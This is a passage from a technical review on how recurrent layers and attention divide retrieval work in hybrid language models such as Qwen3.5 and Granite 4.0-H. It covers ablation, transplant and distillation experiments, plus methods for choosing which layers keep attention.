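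### Why removal alone would suggest a bypass

The researchers removed each recurrent block by zeroing its mixers. In a separate test, they replaced the block's output at the last token with its output from a prompt that had the same list but a question about a different key. The logit gap in the table is the right value's logit minus a wrong value's logit.

| Block | Accuracy without it | Logit gap without it | Reader's attention on the right entry without it | Answers redirected by transplant |
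|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 100% | 23.8 | 0.83 | – |
| Encode, layers 0–2 | 1% | about 0.2 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Address, layers 16–18 | 100% | 11.6 | 0.06 | 99% |

Without the Address block, layer 19 almost stops attending to the right entry and the logit gap halves. Accuracy alone would suggest that the model bypasses the block, because two later attention layers, 23 and 27, recover the value and the model still answers correctly. According to the paper, the recurrent blocks after layer 19 carry a weaker signal of which key the question names. The Address block's stronger signal normally outweighs it, so a transplant can redirect nearly every answer even though removing the block changes none.

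The Address block therefore contributes on these prompts, but the rest of the model can compensate for its removal. Compensation was only partial when the list gave each value before its key: accuracy without the block fell to 76%. Smaller models compensate less. Removing the corresponding block lowered accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0% in Granite 4.0-H 1B, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2.

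### The recurrent state carries the key in question

Removing the Address block could have damaged the reader's query, the keys it has to match, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers ran the model with and without the block, then recomputed the reader's attention with the query from one run and the keys from the other. They measured selectivity, the log attention on the correct entry minus the average log attention on the others.

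The Address block acts mainly on the query. In the intact model, selectivity was 5.45, which means the right entry received about 230 times as much attention as a typical rival. Computing the query without the block reduced selectivity to 1.36, a ratio of about 4, and the right entry came first in only about half the prompts. Computing the keys without the block reduced selectivity only to 4.80, a ratio of about 120, and the right entry always came first.

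To test whether the Address block relies on its memory, the researchers transplanted only the recurrent states of its three layers, taken just before the last token. The answer followed the transplanted state in 99% of cases. When they instead transplanted the block's input at the last token and kept the original state, the answer never changed. Transplanting the states of the Encode block, or of the block just before the Address block, also had no effect.

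This is strong evidence that the model uses its recurrent state, but only over a short distance. The start of the answer repeats the key, so "mango" appears a few tokens before the end of the prompt. The state needs to hold the key named in the question, while attention reaches back to the list. This fits Qiao and colleagues' finding that limiting recurrent layers to recent tokens hardly affects predictions that depend on distant text.

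Several earlier blocks seem to help the Address block, and they can substitute for each other. The Address block's output still redirected the answer when the researchers computed it with any one of three earlier blocks left out, but not with all three left out.

### Retrieval does not need the first block's memory

Removing the Encode block does far more damage than removing the Address block, but that damage is weaker evidence that the model uses recurrence. The researchers changed an entry from "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", then gave the later layers the Encode output for "red" at that position. In tests of this kind, the model returned the original value 98% of the time. Replacing the raw token vector, before any layer had processed it, made the model return the original value 100% of the time, so the information was available without the block.

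This explains why replacing the whole block with the token-by-token linear map described earlier leaves retrieval at 100%, although it raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.6 to 44.7.

The linear map raises loss by about 1.4, while zeroing the block's mixers raises it by about 4.6. The map avoids more than two-thirds of the increase caused by zeroing, probably because it gives later layers the kind of input they received in training. The remaining increase of 1.4 suggests that the block does more for ordinary text than for this retrieval task, perhaps by combining neighbouring tokens.

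### Moving the Address block between model families

The researchers also tested whether one model could use an Address block from another. Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H represent information differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' internal vectors and left both models' weights unchanged.

They first copied only the block's output at the last token. They then replaced the whole block, so the donor's layers processed the receiving model's prompt. The last four columns of the table show retrieval accuracy in the receiving model.

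| Donor → receiver | Answers redirected by copied output | Block removed | Linear map in its place | Donor block, mixers zeroed | Donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B → Granite 1B | 98% | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite 1B → Qwen 0.8B | 91% | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen 9B → Granite 7B | 99% | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite 7B → Qwen 9B | 83% | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

(The removals here seem to include the feed-forward networks, which may be why Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 30% and not the 13% above.)

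In three of the four cases, the donor block restores most of the lost retrieval. The fitted maps alone can't explain this, because accuracy stays low when the donor's mixers output zeros. The donor's recurrent layers must be moving useful information between positions.

Transfer from Granite 7B to Qwen3.5-9B is much weaker. The researchers cut Qwen off after layer 19 so that later attention layers couldn't repair the answer. The intact model then scored 75%, and the donor block recovered only about a quarter of what was lost through removal. Granite 7B uses two attention layers as readers, each with its own Address block. Those blocks may not work properly in another model without the attention layer that normally separates them.

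The paper suggests that guiding retrieval may be a general role of recurrent layers in hybrids, but its evidence comes from only two model families. Because the experiment uses fitted maps, it shows only that the two blocks are interchangeable after translation. They could still compute their outputs differently.

### Redundancy in larger models

The researchers repeated the removal and transplant tests in six Qwen3.5 models. The figures below are averages across the three prompt formats, which is why the 9B model scores 92% after removal here and 100% in the earlier table.

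| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In models up to 9B, one Address block guides three attention layers, because what the first layer reads also influences the later two. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different attention layers, and no single block can redirect the answer.

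Ablations can be misleading. In the 27B model, removing five blocks of recurrent layers (15 of 48) had no effect on accuracy, but replacing the output of those blocks with their output from another prompt changed 98% of the answers.

However, redundancy doesn't simply increase with size. Accuracy fell to 34% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. It also has fewer layers than the 27B model. Because the comparison includes only one mixture-of-experts model, it is unclear whether the experts, the depth or something else made the difference.

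Eight pairs of common words are also an easy test. A model whose other components can make up for the loss of its Address blocks on such a list might fail if the list were longer or the question further from the end. All the prompts were short and synthetic, so the experiments can't show how much ordinary retrieval depends on this circuit.

### Questions that need two lookups

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) gives partly independent support, using harder questions and other model families. It tests models on stories in which, for example, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To find the ball, a model has to retrieve "Alice", which the question doesn't contain, and then use it as the key for a second lookup.

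Researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another, one layer at a time. They arranged the facts so that the model would name a different place depending on whether the copied vector held the finished answer, the key "Alice" or the position of a fact in the list. In all twelve models tested, both hybrids and Transformers, the key had its greatest effect just before a layer with attention, which then turned the key into an answer.

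Attention performed 95% of this conversion in Nemotron-H, although only four of the model's 28 mixers are attention layers. In each of the five sequential hybrids, recurrent layers contributed at most an eighth of it, mainly by carrying the key to the attention layer that used it. The key became much easier to read from the residual stream at an earlier attention layer, so attention probably did both lookups, and recurrent layers carried the result of the first to the second.

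To test directly whether recurrent layers carry information for the lookup, Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with outputs from a story about Bob. This weakened the lookup for Alice and partly switched it to Bob in all four hybrids. As a control, they replaced layers that seemed to contribute almost nothing to the key. In Nemotron-H, this produced nearly as much of Bob's lookup but left Alice's almost intact. The selected layers are therefore important for the original lookup, but the evidence that they specify the new one is weaker.

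A more specific case is recurrent layer 37 in a model that the paper calls Nano. Nano's last two attention layers both convert the key into an answer. The key loses much of its effect after the first conversion, then regains strength at layer 37. After Kale and colleagues had removed the key from the earlier layers, replacing layer 37's output removed 64% of the remaining effect, while replacing a comparison layer in the same stretch removed none.

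### Some recurrent layers can retrieve by themselves

The hybrids in the study have between two and eight recurrent layers after their last attention layer. These layers can't pass a key to attention, so any lookup they perform has to use their own memory. Kale and colleagues replaced that memory with one from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of the seven hybrids, this raised the probability of Alice's new place relative to her old one by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7.

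Such an effect is usually too small to change the answer. If attention has already made "garden" 55 times as likely as "kitchen", cutting that ratio by a factor of 2.7 still leaves "garden" about 20 times as likely. When Kale and colleagues skipped the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the exchange changed the top answer in an additional 22% of stories in Nemotron-H and 11% in Granite 4.0-H Small. The increase was less than 5% in the other two models.

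The recurrent layers found the fact mainly by its key. When Kale and colleagues moved facts to different rows, the answer followed Alice's name more than her original row. In these four models, attention is therefore not the only component that retrieves facts, although Michalak and Abreu's claim of complete segregation would require it to be.

But not all hybrids have this ability, and it doesn't always extend to other kinds of facts. Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 showed no such effect, although they also use Mamba-2. A 9-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pruned from the 12B one did show it. In Nemotron-H, the effect disappeared when the facts linked names to numbers instead of places.

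### Preparing the keys

Attention also needs keys that match the query, so the key stored at "wood" typically has to contain information about "mango", the word before it. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), Cheng, Xu and colleagues examined how that information gets there. They used repeated pairs, where a model that has seen "Anna Oslo" should predict "Oslo" when "Anna" appears again.

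Disrupting the information about the preceding word before it reached attention layer 19 of Qwen3.5-4B reduced the margin for the right answer by 1.44. Restoring only the original key inside layer 19 recovered 1.42 of that, or 98.3%, while restoring the value or the query recovered much less.

This result and the one in *Who Asks, Who Answers* can both be true, even though the keys in that study hardly depended on the recurrent layers just before layer 19. The larger model could have prepared its keys in earlier layers, and the studies used different prompts and interventions.

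Recurrence isn't essential for preparing keys. In small hybrids that Cheng and colleagues trained, sliding-window layers also prepared them, even with a two-token window. In their small recurrent hybrids, retrieval depended heavily on the short convolution that feeds the recurrent layer's queries. Some of the recurrent layers' contribution may therefore come from the convolution's access to neighbouring tokens rather than from long-term storage in the state.

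The division of work between recurrent layers and attention can also change with training. When Cheng and colleagues made the recurrent state of a small model retain more, the model still recalled items well, but its attention keys contained little information about the preceding word. It retrieved the answer from its recurrent state instead. Two hybrids with the same recall score can therefore rely on different components.

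### Telling attention how far back a token is

Kimi K3, like Jamba, uses no position encoding ("NoPE") in its attention layers, so they have no explicit signal of token order. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how the other layers can supply it.

Suppose a sliding-window layer outputs the average of the latest 64 tokens, and these tokens are unrelated to each other. Two neighbouring outputs share 63 of their 64 inputs, while outputs 32 positions apart share half. For a window of $w$ tokens, the similarity of two outputs at distance $d$ is

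$$c(d) \approx \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{w}\right)$$

Vectors at nearby positions are more alike than distant ones, and attention can learn queries and keys that favour this similarity. It can then prefer recent tokens without an explicit position signal. Full attention without position encoding can't maintain this pattern over long texts, because an average over all earlier tokens changes less and less as the text grows. At position 1,000, that average shares 99% of its inputs with the average ten positions earlier.

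Dawes and colleagues found the predicted patterns in models with up to 350 million parameters. The attention layers' preference for recent tokens was weak at first and developed during training. Most of their experiments used sliding windows, but they report a similar effect with Kimi Delta Attention. These results may explain why Jamba works without explicit positions, though they come from models much smaller than Kimi K3.

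### Answer language and persona

Recurrent layers also have effects beyond finding an item. Afendulev and colleagues gave models an instruction such as "Answer only in French", kept either the recurrent state or attention's stored keys and values, and then asked a question in English. The table shows how often the models answered in the requested language.

| Model | Both kept | Recurrent state only | Keys and values only |
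|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 83% | 8% |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 97% | 72% | 1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 94% | 77% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 94% | 79% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 96% | 41% | 25% |

Attention alone could often retrieve the instruction without making the model follow it. When asked which language it should use, Qwen3.5-9B with only attention's keys and values gave the correct name in English 90% of the time and in the requested language 5% of the time. With only the recurrent state, the figures were 10% and 95%.

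Dropping one kind of memory puts the model in an unusual condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined real memories from two prompts. They took the attention keys and values from the first prompt and the recurrent state from the second. In Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of the answers gave the value from the first prompt in the language of the second.

The separation was weaker in Falcon-H1-34B, where about 72% of answers followed both sources in this way. When the instruction described a persona, such as a pirate, that model kept the style more often with only keys and values (33%) than with only the recurrent state (18%). The instructions were short and came just before the question, so the results don't show how long a recurrent state can preserve them.

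The recurrent state seems to keep the general meaning of a text better than its exact words. Afendulev and colleagues showed models a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked if it contained "sleep". With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. With only keys and values, it made no such errors. The result was less clear for Qwen3.5-27B, which had an error rate of 29% in both conditions.

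Exact retrieval fails when it relies on the recurrent state alone. This is consistent with the retrieval that Kale and colleagues found, because their effect mostly changed the odds of different answers without changing which answer was most likely.

A software problem can also make the recurrent state seem useless. Many implementations ignore a restored state when they process a question as one chunk, without giving an error. Afendulev and colleagues found this problem in one model and fixed it by feeding in the question one token at a time. If they had missed it, they would have wrongly concluded that the model bypassed its recurrent state.

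### Tracking people, objects and topics

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examined which tokens in ordinary text benefit most from recurrence. It compared Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid, which gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability on average for content words such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% more for function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage nearly disappeared when a token completed a long sequence that had occurred earlier in the text, which attention can copy.

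Synthetic tests showed a similar pattern. The hybrid did better at choosing the right pronoun for a person introduced earlier and at tracking which object had which property, while the Transformer did better at closing an open bracket. All three tests require information from earlier in the text, so distance alone can't explain the difference.

Li and Merrill suggest that recurrence helps a model follow a changing situation. For example, if a program sets a, b and c to 1, 2 and 3 and then swaps a and c, the model must then treat a as 3. Under standard theoretical assumptions, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't in general follow arbitrarily long sequences of such updates, but suitable versions of Gated DeltaNet can.

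They hypothesize that this ability is linked to the gains on content words. Comparing two complete models can't show which layers produced a particular prediction. Their smaller models provide more direct evidence about recurrence, because one had no attention. At 1 billion parameters, this model predicted content words better than a Transformer when it couldn't copy them from earlier text, but its loss on repeated five-token sequences was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the Transformer's.

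When Lee and colleagues let only attention carry the context to the question, Qwen3.5 kept 63% of its normal accuracy if the answer appeared word for word in the context, but 46% if it did not. It kept 60% on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several. The recurrent state therefore seems to matter more when a model has to combine or infer information. The questions may have differed in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap.

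Ordinary fine-tuning did not increase this use of the state. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy with only the recurrent route stayed at about 5%. Adding the training objective that forces information through the state raised this to 22.8%. Accuracy with attention alone changed little, from 25.0% to 23.7%. Most of the overall improvement came on questions about longer texts.

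## How much attention does a hybrid need, and how much recurrence?

A hybrid's design, like its training objective, can change how much it uses its recurrent state. Researchers can help show what attention contributes by comparing the abilities of models that differ only in how much attention they contain. In these experiments, adding attention improves retrieval but barely changes scores on general language tasks, and a small amount in the right places brings most of the improvement. Fewer experiments vary the recurrent components, but they suggest that retrieval depends on them too.

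### Retrieval changes with the ratio

Wang and colleagues trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The models used six kinds of recurrent layer, with 3 to 24 recurrent layers for each full-attention layer or no attention at all. The general score in the table averages six tests, including HellaSwag. The recall score comes from RULER, a set of long-context tests, and covers the four kinds of recurrent layer that gave meaningful results.

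| Recurrent layers per attention layer | General language tasks | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 47.2 | 25.6 |
| 24 | 47.6 | 33.8 |
| 12 | 47.8 | 34.0 |
| 6 | 48.0 | 39.0 |
| 3 | 47.9 | 39.7 |

The general score varies by less than a point, while recall rises by 14 points. More than half of that rise comes from the first step, from no attention layers to one in 25. Wang and colleagues write that recall nearly doubles between the 24:1 and 3:1 ratios, but their averages show an increase of about 17%. A gap of a few points between neighbouring ratios may be chance, because individual models' scores are erratic. The DeltaNet hybrid, for example, scored 41.7 at 24:1 but only 35.2 at 12:1.

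Even within RULER, the ratio matters only for some tasks. With more attention, models got better at finding one item among several keys, but not at picking out the most common words in a text.

Pure recurrent models and Transformers reach similar scores on general tasks, so either component can learn what these tasks require. A hybrid may therefore use attention on them even if scores stay flat as the ratio of attention to recurrence changes. The ratio experiment can't show which component a particular hybrid uses.

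### Strong recurrent layers are not always the best partners

Without attention, Gated DeltaNet scored 35.6 on recall and HGRN2, another gated recurrent layer, scored 20.3. With one attention layer for every six recurrent ones, they scored 42.5 and 43.4. Adding attention erased the 15-point difference, which would be expected if the attention layers were doing most of the retrieval.

Attention does not seem to do all of the retrieval, though, because the choice of recurrent layer still affects recall when attention is present. Hybrids with RetNet, whose forgetting factor is fixed, had almost no recall at any ratio, while a Transformer of the same size scored 42.3. The attention layers evidently could not retrieve when combined with RetNet layers, which fits the evidence that recurrent layers help prepare queries and keys.

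Wang and colleagues blame the fixed forgetting factor but didn't test this with ablations. It can't be the whole explanation. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* describes converted hybrids with Lightning Attention, which updates its state in the same way, and some of them found the easiest needles at 256,000 tokens every time. Those models inherited attention layers that could already retrieve, whereas the RetNet hybrids had to learn retrieval from scratch.

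Wang and colleagues recommend three to six recurrent layers per attention layer, a ratio close to the one developers now use in large models. They tested only up to 1.3 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens.

### Sequential and parallel hybrids at equal compute

Bae and colleagues compared the two layouts in models with about 1 billion parameters, all trained with the same amount of computation. Unlike Falcon-H1, their parallel design has both mixers in only two of its 13 blocks. Each mixer in those blocks is half the usual size, and the other 11 blocks contain only Mamba-2.

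| Model | Blocks | Loss | Accuracy | Memory for 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16 attention | 2.750 | 52.0% | 256 MiB |
| Mamba-2 | 13 Mamba-2 | 2.736 | 53.5% | 13 MiB |
| Sequential hybrid | 2 attention, 11 Mamba-2 | 2.716 | 54.0% | 43 MiB |
| Parallel hybrid | 2 mixed, 11 Mamba-2 | 2.709 | 54.9% | 38 MiB |

The parallel hybrid is slightly ahead, although a difference of 0.007 in loss is small. Both hybrids beat both of the pure models.

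Bae and colleagues also varied the ratio in the sequential design, this time with equal training data. Loss was 2.758 with Mamba-2 alone, 2.741 with one attention block and 12 Mamba-2 blocks, 2.725 with seven of each, and 2.750 with attention alone. A single attention block therefore gives about half of the even mix's improvement over pure Mamba-2. Compared with the even mix, loss is 0.033 higher without attention and 0.025 higher without Mamba-2, so the two contribute similar amounts to ordinary prediction.

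Larger differences appeared after fine-tuning on particular tasks. On TriviaQA, a question-answering test, Mamba-2 scored 36.5, the sequential hybrid 51.7 and the Transformer 51.9, so two attention blocks were enough to close almost all of the gap. On SQuAD, where models answer questions about a passage, all three scored about 55, even though Mamba-2 has no attention.

The hybrids also found needles in texts up to about 1.5 times as long as those in training, which neither component could do alone. The Transformer's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond the training length, and pure Mamba-2 had trouble with distant needles. The Transformer probably failed because its position encoding doesn't extend to unfamiliar distances. The recurrent layers may give the hybrid's attention more robust information about token order, but confirming this would require an ablation.

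In the parallel blocks, giving attention a larger share of the width lowered the loss. Bae and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is the more critical component. Falcon-H1's ablations seem to suggest the opposite, since removing Mamba-2 raised the loss more than removing attention did. The results can both be right, because widening attention measures the value of adding a little more of it, while an ablation measures the damage from removing a component entirely. Falcon-H1 also has far more Mamba-2 than attention, so removing Mamba-2 takes away more of the model.

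### Ten attention heads out of 512

Ratios count all attention layers equally. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* instead examines how few well-chosen attention heads a converted model needs. The researchers started with Llama-3.2-1B, a Transformer with 512 attention heads. They switched off one head at a time, measured accuracy on a synthetic key-value test, and ranked the heads by how much accuracy fell. They kept the top few and replaced the rest with recurrent heads based on Mamba-2.

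The new heads first learned to reproduce the outputs of the original blocks. The whole model then learned to match a Transformer's predictions, with 12 billion tokens of training in total.

The second and third columns below give each model's average score as a percentage of the original model's. The knowledge tasks are six tests, including PIQA and HellaSwag. The retrieval-heavy tasks are MMLU, GSM8K, SWDE, the key-value test, and LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage.

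| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tasks | Retrieval-heavy tasks | Key-value test | SWDE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 42.1% |
| 20 | 101.9 | 95.8 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 43.0% |
| 512, after the same distillation | 103.0 | 98.2 | 99.4% | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 99.3% | 78.6% | 46.0% |

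Keeping ten attention heads, or 2% of the total, recovers 95% of the original model's average on retrieval-heavy tasks. The knowledge tasks need no attention heads. The result is similar in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where keeping 10 of 336 heads raises the retrieval average from 52.1% to 96.4% of the original's.

The 95% figure makes the recovery look more uniform than it is. One of the five tasks in the average is the key-value test, the kind of task the researchers used to choose the heads, and it accounts for almost 60% of the improvement between zero and ten heads. Without it, the average still rises substantially, from 66% to 93% of the original's. The MMLU score recovers less than half of what it lost.

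Placement mattered more than number. The researchers also built hybrids that kept every head in three of the 16 layers, 96 heads in all. Keeping layers 4, 9 and 14 recovered 95.5% of the retrieval average, but keeping layers 1, 6 and 11 recovered only 82.1%, less than the model with ten chosen heads. Layers 4 and 9 contain the two heads that ranked highest in the original. (The abstract states that comparable hybrids must keep at least 25% of the heads. The model with layers 4, 9 and 14 kept 19%.)

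### What is left for the recurrent heads

The count of critical recurrent heads, 5 out of 492, can understate their importance. Removing one recurrent head in layer 9 lowered key-value accuracy to 1.6%, about as much damage as removing one of the most important attention heads. Removing any one of the other four left accuracy between 50% and 67%. Testing heads one at a time also can't show what the remaining 487 do together.

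The researchers then shrank the recurrent state in the version with 20 attention heads.

| State size | Knowledge tasks | Retrieval-heavy tasks | Key-value test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 101.9 | 95.8 | 99.3% |
| 16 | 99.3 | 92.1 | 95.4% |
| 8 | 102.1 | 90.0 | 90.0% |
| 4 | 101.0 | 81.0 | 72.6% |

The paper concludes that shrinking the recurrent state eightfold, from 64 to 8, does little harm, because large states mostly compensate for missing attention. The knowledge scores support this. On the key-value test, however, errors rise from 0.7% to 10%, and the retrieval average falls below the 95% that the paper treats as sufficient. The recurrent state therefore still contributes to retrieval, even when the best attention heads are kept.

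The experiment also has no purely recurrent student as a control. If such a student could keep its knowledge scores with a state size of 8, the smaller state would not depend on the attention heads.

The paper calculates that using fewer heads and smaller states together reduces memory for a text of 4,096 tokens from the original model's 134 MB to 11 MB. But that calculation combines 10 heads with a state size of 8, whereas the accuracy results for small states come from the model with 20 heads.

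### Losing a component and learning without it

Llama-3.2-1B would break if someone simply switched off all 512 of its attention heads. Yet the student with no attention heads matches it on knowledge tasks. The two facts are compatible because they concern different costs. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of a model trained with a component, and let $L$ be its loss with that component on or off:

$$\text{cost of losing it} = L(\theta^*, \text{off}) - L(\theta^*, \text{on})$$

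$$\text{cost of learning without it} = \min_\theta L(\theta, \text{off}) - L(\theta^*, \text{on})$$

Ablations estimate how much the loss rises when a component is removed and the weights stay at $\theta^*$. Retraining estimates how much it rises when the weights are optimised again without that component. In principle the second rise can't be larger, because the minimum is taken over every possible set of weights, including $\theta^*$. Distillation helps the model further by putting a trained recurrent layer where the attention was.

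Li and colleagues ranked the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B by how much each one needs softmax attention, and the rank of layer 1 (counting from 0) depended heavily on the method. Seven rankings came from bypassing the mixer in one layer without retraining, and layer 1 was first or second in all of them. Six other rankings came from training models with linear attention in different layers, and layer 1 was last in all six, although two of those are averages of the others. The finished model relies heavily on attention in layer 1, but linear attention can learn to replace it there.

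The reversal isn't universal. In Llama-3.2-3B, bypassing always ranked layer 0 first. Four of the six rankings with retraining placed it among the last three of 28 layers, but another placed it first.

### Choosing which layers or heads keep attention

Because conversion retrains the model, developers need to find the layers or heads where recurrence makes a poor substitute. Several recent methods try to do this with different signals:

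| Method | Unit | Signal | Retraining during selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-aware distillation | head | accuracy lost on a key-value test when the head is off | no |
| KL-guided selection | layer | match with the original's predictions when the layer regains attention | yes |
| FlashMorph | layer | a gate between attention and its linear replacement | gates only |
| HydraHead | head | effect of inserting the head's output from another prompt | no |

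In KL-guided selection, Li and colleagues first convert every layer to linear attention. They then restore softmax attention in one layer, train the model on up to 700 million tokens, and compare its predictions $q$ with the original's predictions $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum is over all possible next tokens and is zero if the predictions are identical. They repeat this for every layer, then keep attention in the layers with the lowest values.

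Qwen2.5-3B scored 86.3% on RULER with attention in the chosen quarter of its layers and Gated DeltaNet in the rest. It scored 69.0% with evenly spaced attention layers, and the original model scored 91.7%. Choosing the layers helped Llama-3.2-3B more, raising its score from 46.1% with even spacing to 75.4%. On commonsense tests, one softmax layer was enough to come close to the original model, much as in the models Wang and colleagues trained from scratch.

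The same study shows that ranking layers by the damage caused by removing them can choose poorly. When only about one layer in eight could keep attention, Qwen2.5-3B scored 25.4% with layers ranked by damage on a key-value test, compared with 44.1% for even spacing and 66.2% for KL-guided selection. The removal ranking used two of its few places on layers 0 and 1. A similar signal worked well for choosing individual heads in retrieval-aware distillation, perhaps because a head is a small enough unit to separate retrieval from a layer's other functions.

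FlashMorph, the method in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, considers all layers at once. Each layer contains both its original attention and a trained linear replacement, with a gate $\alpha$ between them:

$$H_{\text{mix}} = \alpha H_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha) H_{\text{lin}}$$

Training adjusts only the gates, so that the model's internal vectors match the original model's while it recalls passkeys from long texts. A penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the gates pushes each layer towards linear attention unless it needs the original attention to match those vectors. The layers with the largest gates after training keep their original attention. Selecting layers this way took 2.1 GPU hours for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with about 1,070 for KL-guided selection.

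On the hardest needle test at 256,000 tokens, the FlashMorph version of that model scored 73.2%, compared with 27.8% for even spacing and 3.8% for KL-guided selection. These models used Lightning Attention. When the models used Gated DeltaNet instead, FlashMorph scored 70.2% across three other recall tests, almost the same as KL-guided selection at 69.6%. FlashMorph also did not consistently help in a 30-billion-parameter model, where it scored 9.6% on the middle needle test at 256,000 tokens, compared with 19.0% for even spacing.

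In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose between full and linear attention for each head. They transplant one head's output at a time between prompts with different answers and measure how much the correct answer's margin falls. Heads with a large effect keep full attention. A version of Qwen3-1.7B with a 7:1 ratio of linear to full-attention heads matched the long-context performance of a hybrid that mixed whole layers at 3:1.

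### Do the methods choose the same places?

Methods for choosing which layers keep attention agree only in part. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* lists the 7 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers that keep attention under each of four methods. These are FlashMorph, KL-guided selection, HALO (which replaces one layer at a time) and PostNAS (which searches over combinations of layers). With Gated DeltaNet as the replacement, FlashMorph and KL-guided selection share four layers, while two random choices would share 1.75 on average. All four methods keep layers 6, 11 and 21.

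When gated linear attention (GLA) replaces the other attention layers, FlashMorph and KL-guided selection keep only two of the same attention layers, and HALO and KL-guided selection keep none of the same ones. FlashMorph and PostNAS also have only two in common, but their models score 67.7% and 68.5% on the three recall tests. Quite different sets of attention layers can therefore support retrieval about equally well after training.

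The choice of layers still matters. In Qwen2.5-3B, Li and colleagues selected nine layers once with GLA as the replacement and once with Gated DeltaNet. The two sets typically differed by about three layers. When the final model was built with GLA, it scored 69.2% on RULER with the layers selected using GLA and 84.1% with those selected using Gated DeltaNet.

Selection methods probably disagree in part because a layer that performs poorly when it first loses attention may still learn to work without it. FlashMorph ranks layer 1 of Qwen3-1.7B first with both Gated DeltaNet and GLA, while KL-guided selection ranks it 20th. FlashMorph freezes the weights during selection, so a layer can receive a large gate because its linear replacement is still poor, even if further training would improve it.

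The head-based methods are harder to compare because they use different models. Tan and colleagues found that the heads most important for retrieval were concentrated in the deeper layers of the model, whereas the top 20 heads that *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* identifies in Llama-3.2-1B are spread over layers 0 to 11, with none in the last four. Part of this difference may come from how the heads were measured. Tan and colleagues located them by how much each one adds directly to the score of the right answer, which would tend to miss earlier heads that prepare information for later ones. Switching heads off would reveal both the heads that contribute directly and those that prepare information.

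## What follows for interpreting hybrid models?

In a hybrid, recurrent layers can prepare information that other layers use. These recurrent layers have no attention map, the table of weights that shows how much each position draws on each earlier one. If a model bypassed its recurrent layers, researchers could study it with attention maps and other tools built for Transformers and miss little. If the model uses them, an attention map shows which positions it drew on but not how it formed the query. *Who Asks, Who Answers* found that recurrent layers help form that query in Qwen3.5, where three layers in four have no attention map.

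Michalak and Abreu suggest that researchers could study each component on its own if the components had separate functions, but retrieval often involves both. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists questions about recurrent models that earlier work on Transformers did not address, including how a state stores and updates information, whether it packs several features into the same directions, and how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next.

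### Writing a recurrent layer as a matrix

Researchers can calculate a substitute for the missing attention map. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled Mamba's recurrence so that each output becomes a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs:

$$Y = M(X)\,X$$

Each row of $X$ belongs to one token, and the entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in output $i$. The weights depend on the text, hence $M(X)$. For plain linear attention, with $X$ holding the values, the entry is

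$$M_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

and zero for later tokens. The earlier example of interference, in which a query for 10 returned 22, can be extended to three tokens:

| Token | Key | Value | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 10 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 20 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 5 | (1, 0) |

Multiplying each query by the keys up to that point gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 20 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 16 \\ 22 \end{pmatrix}$$

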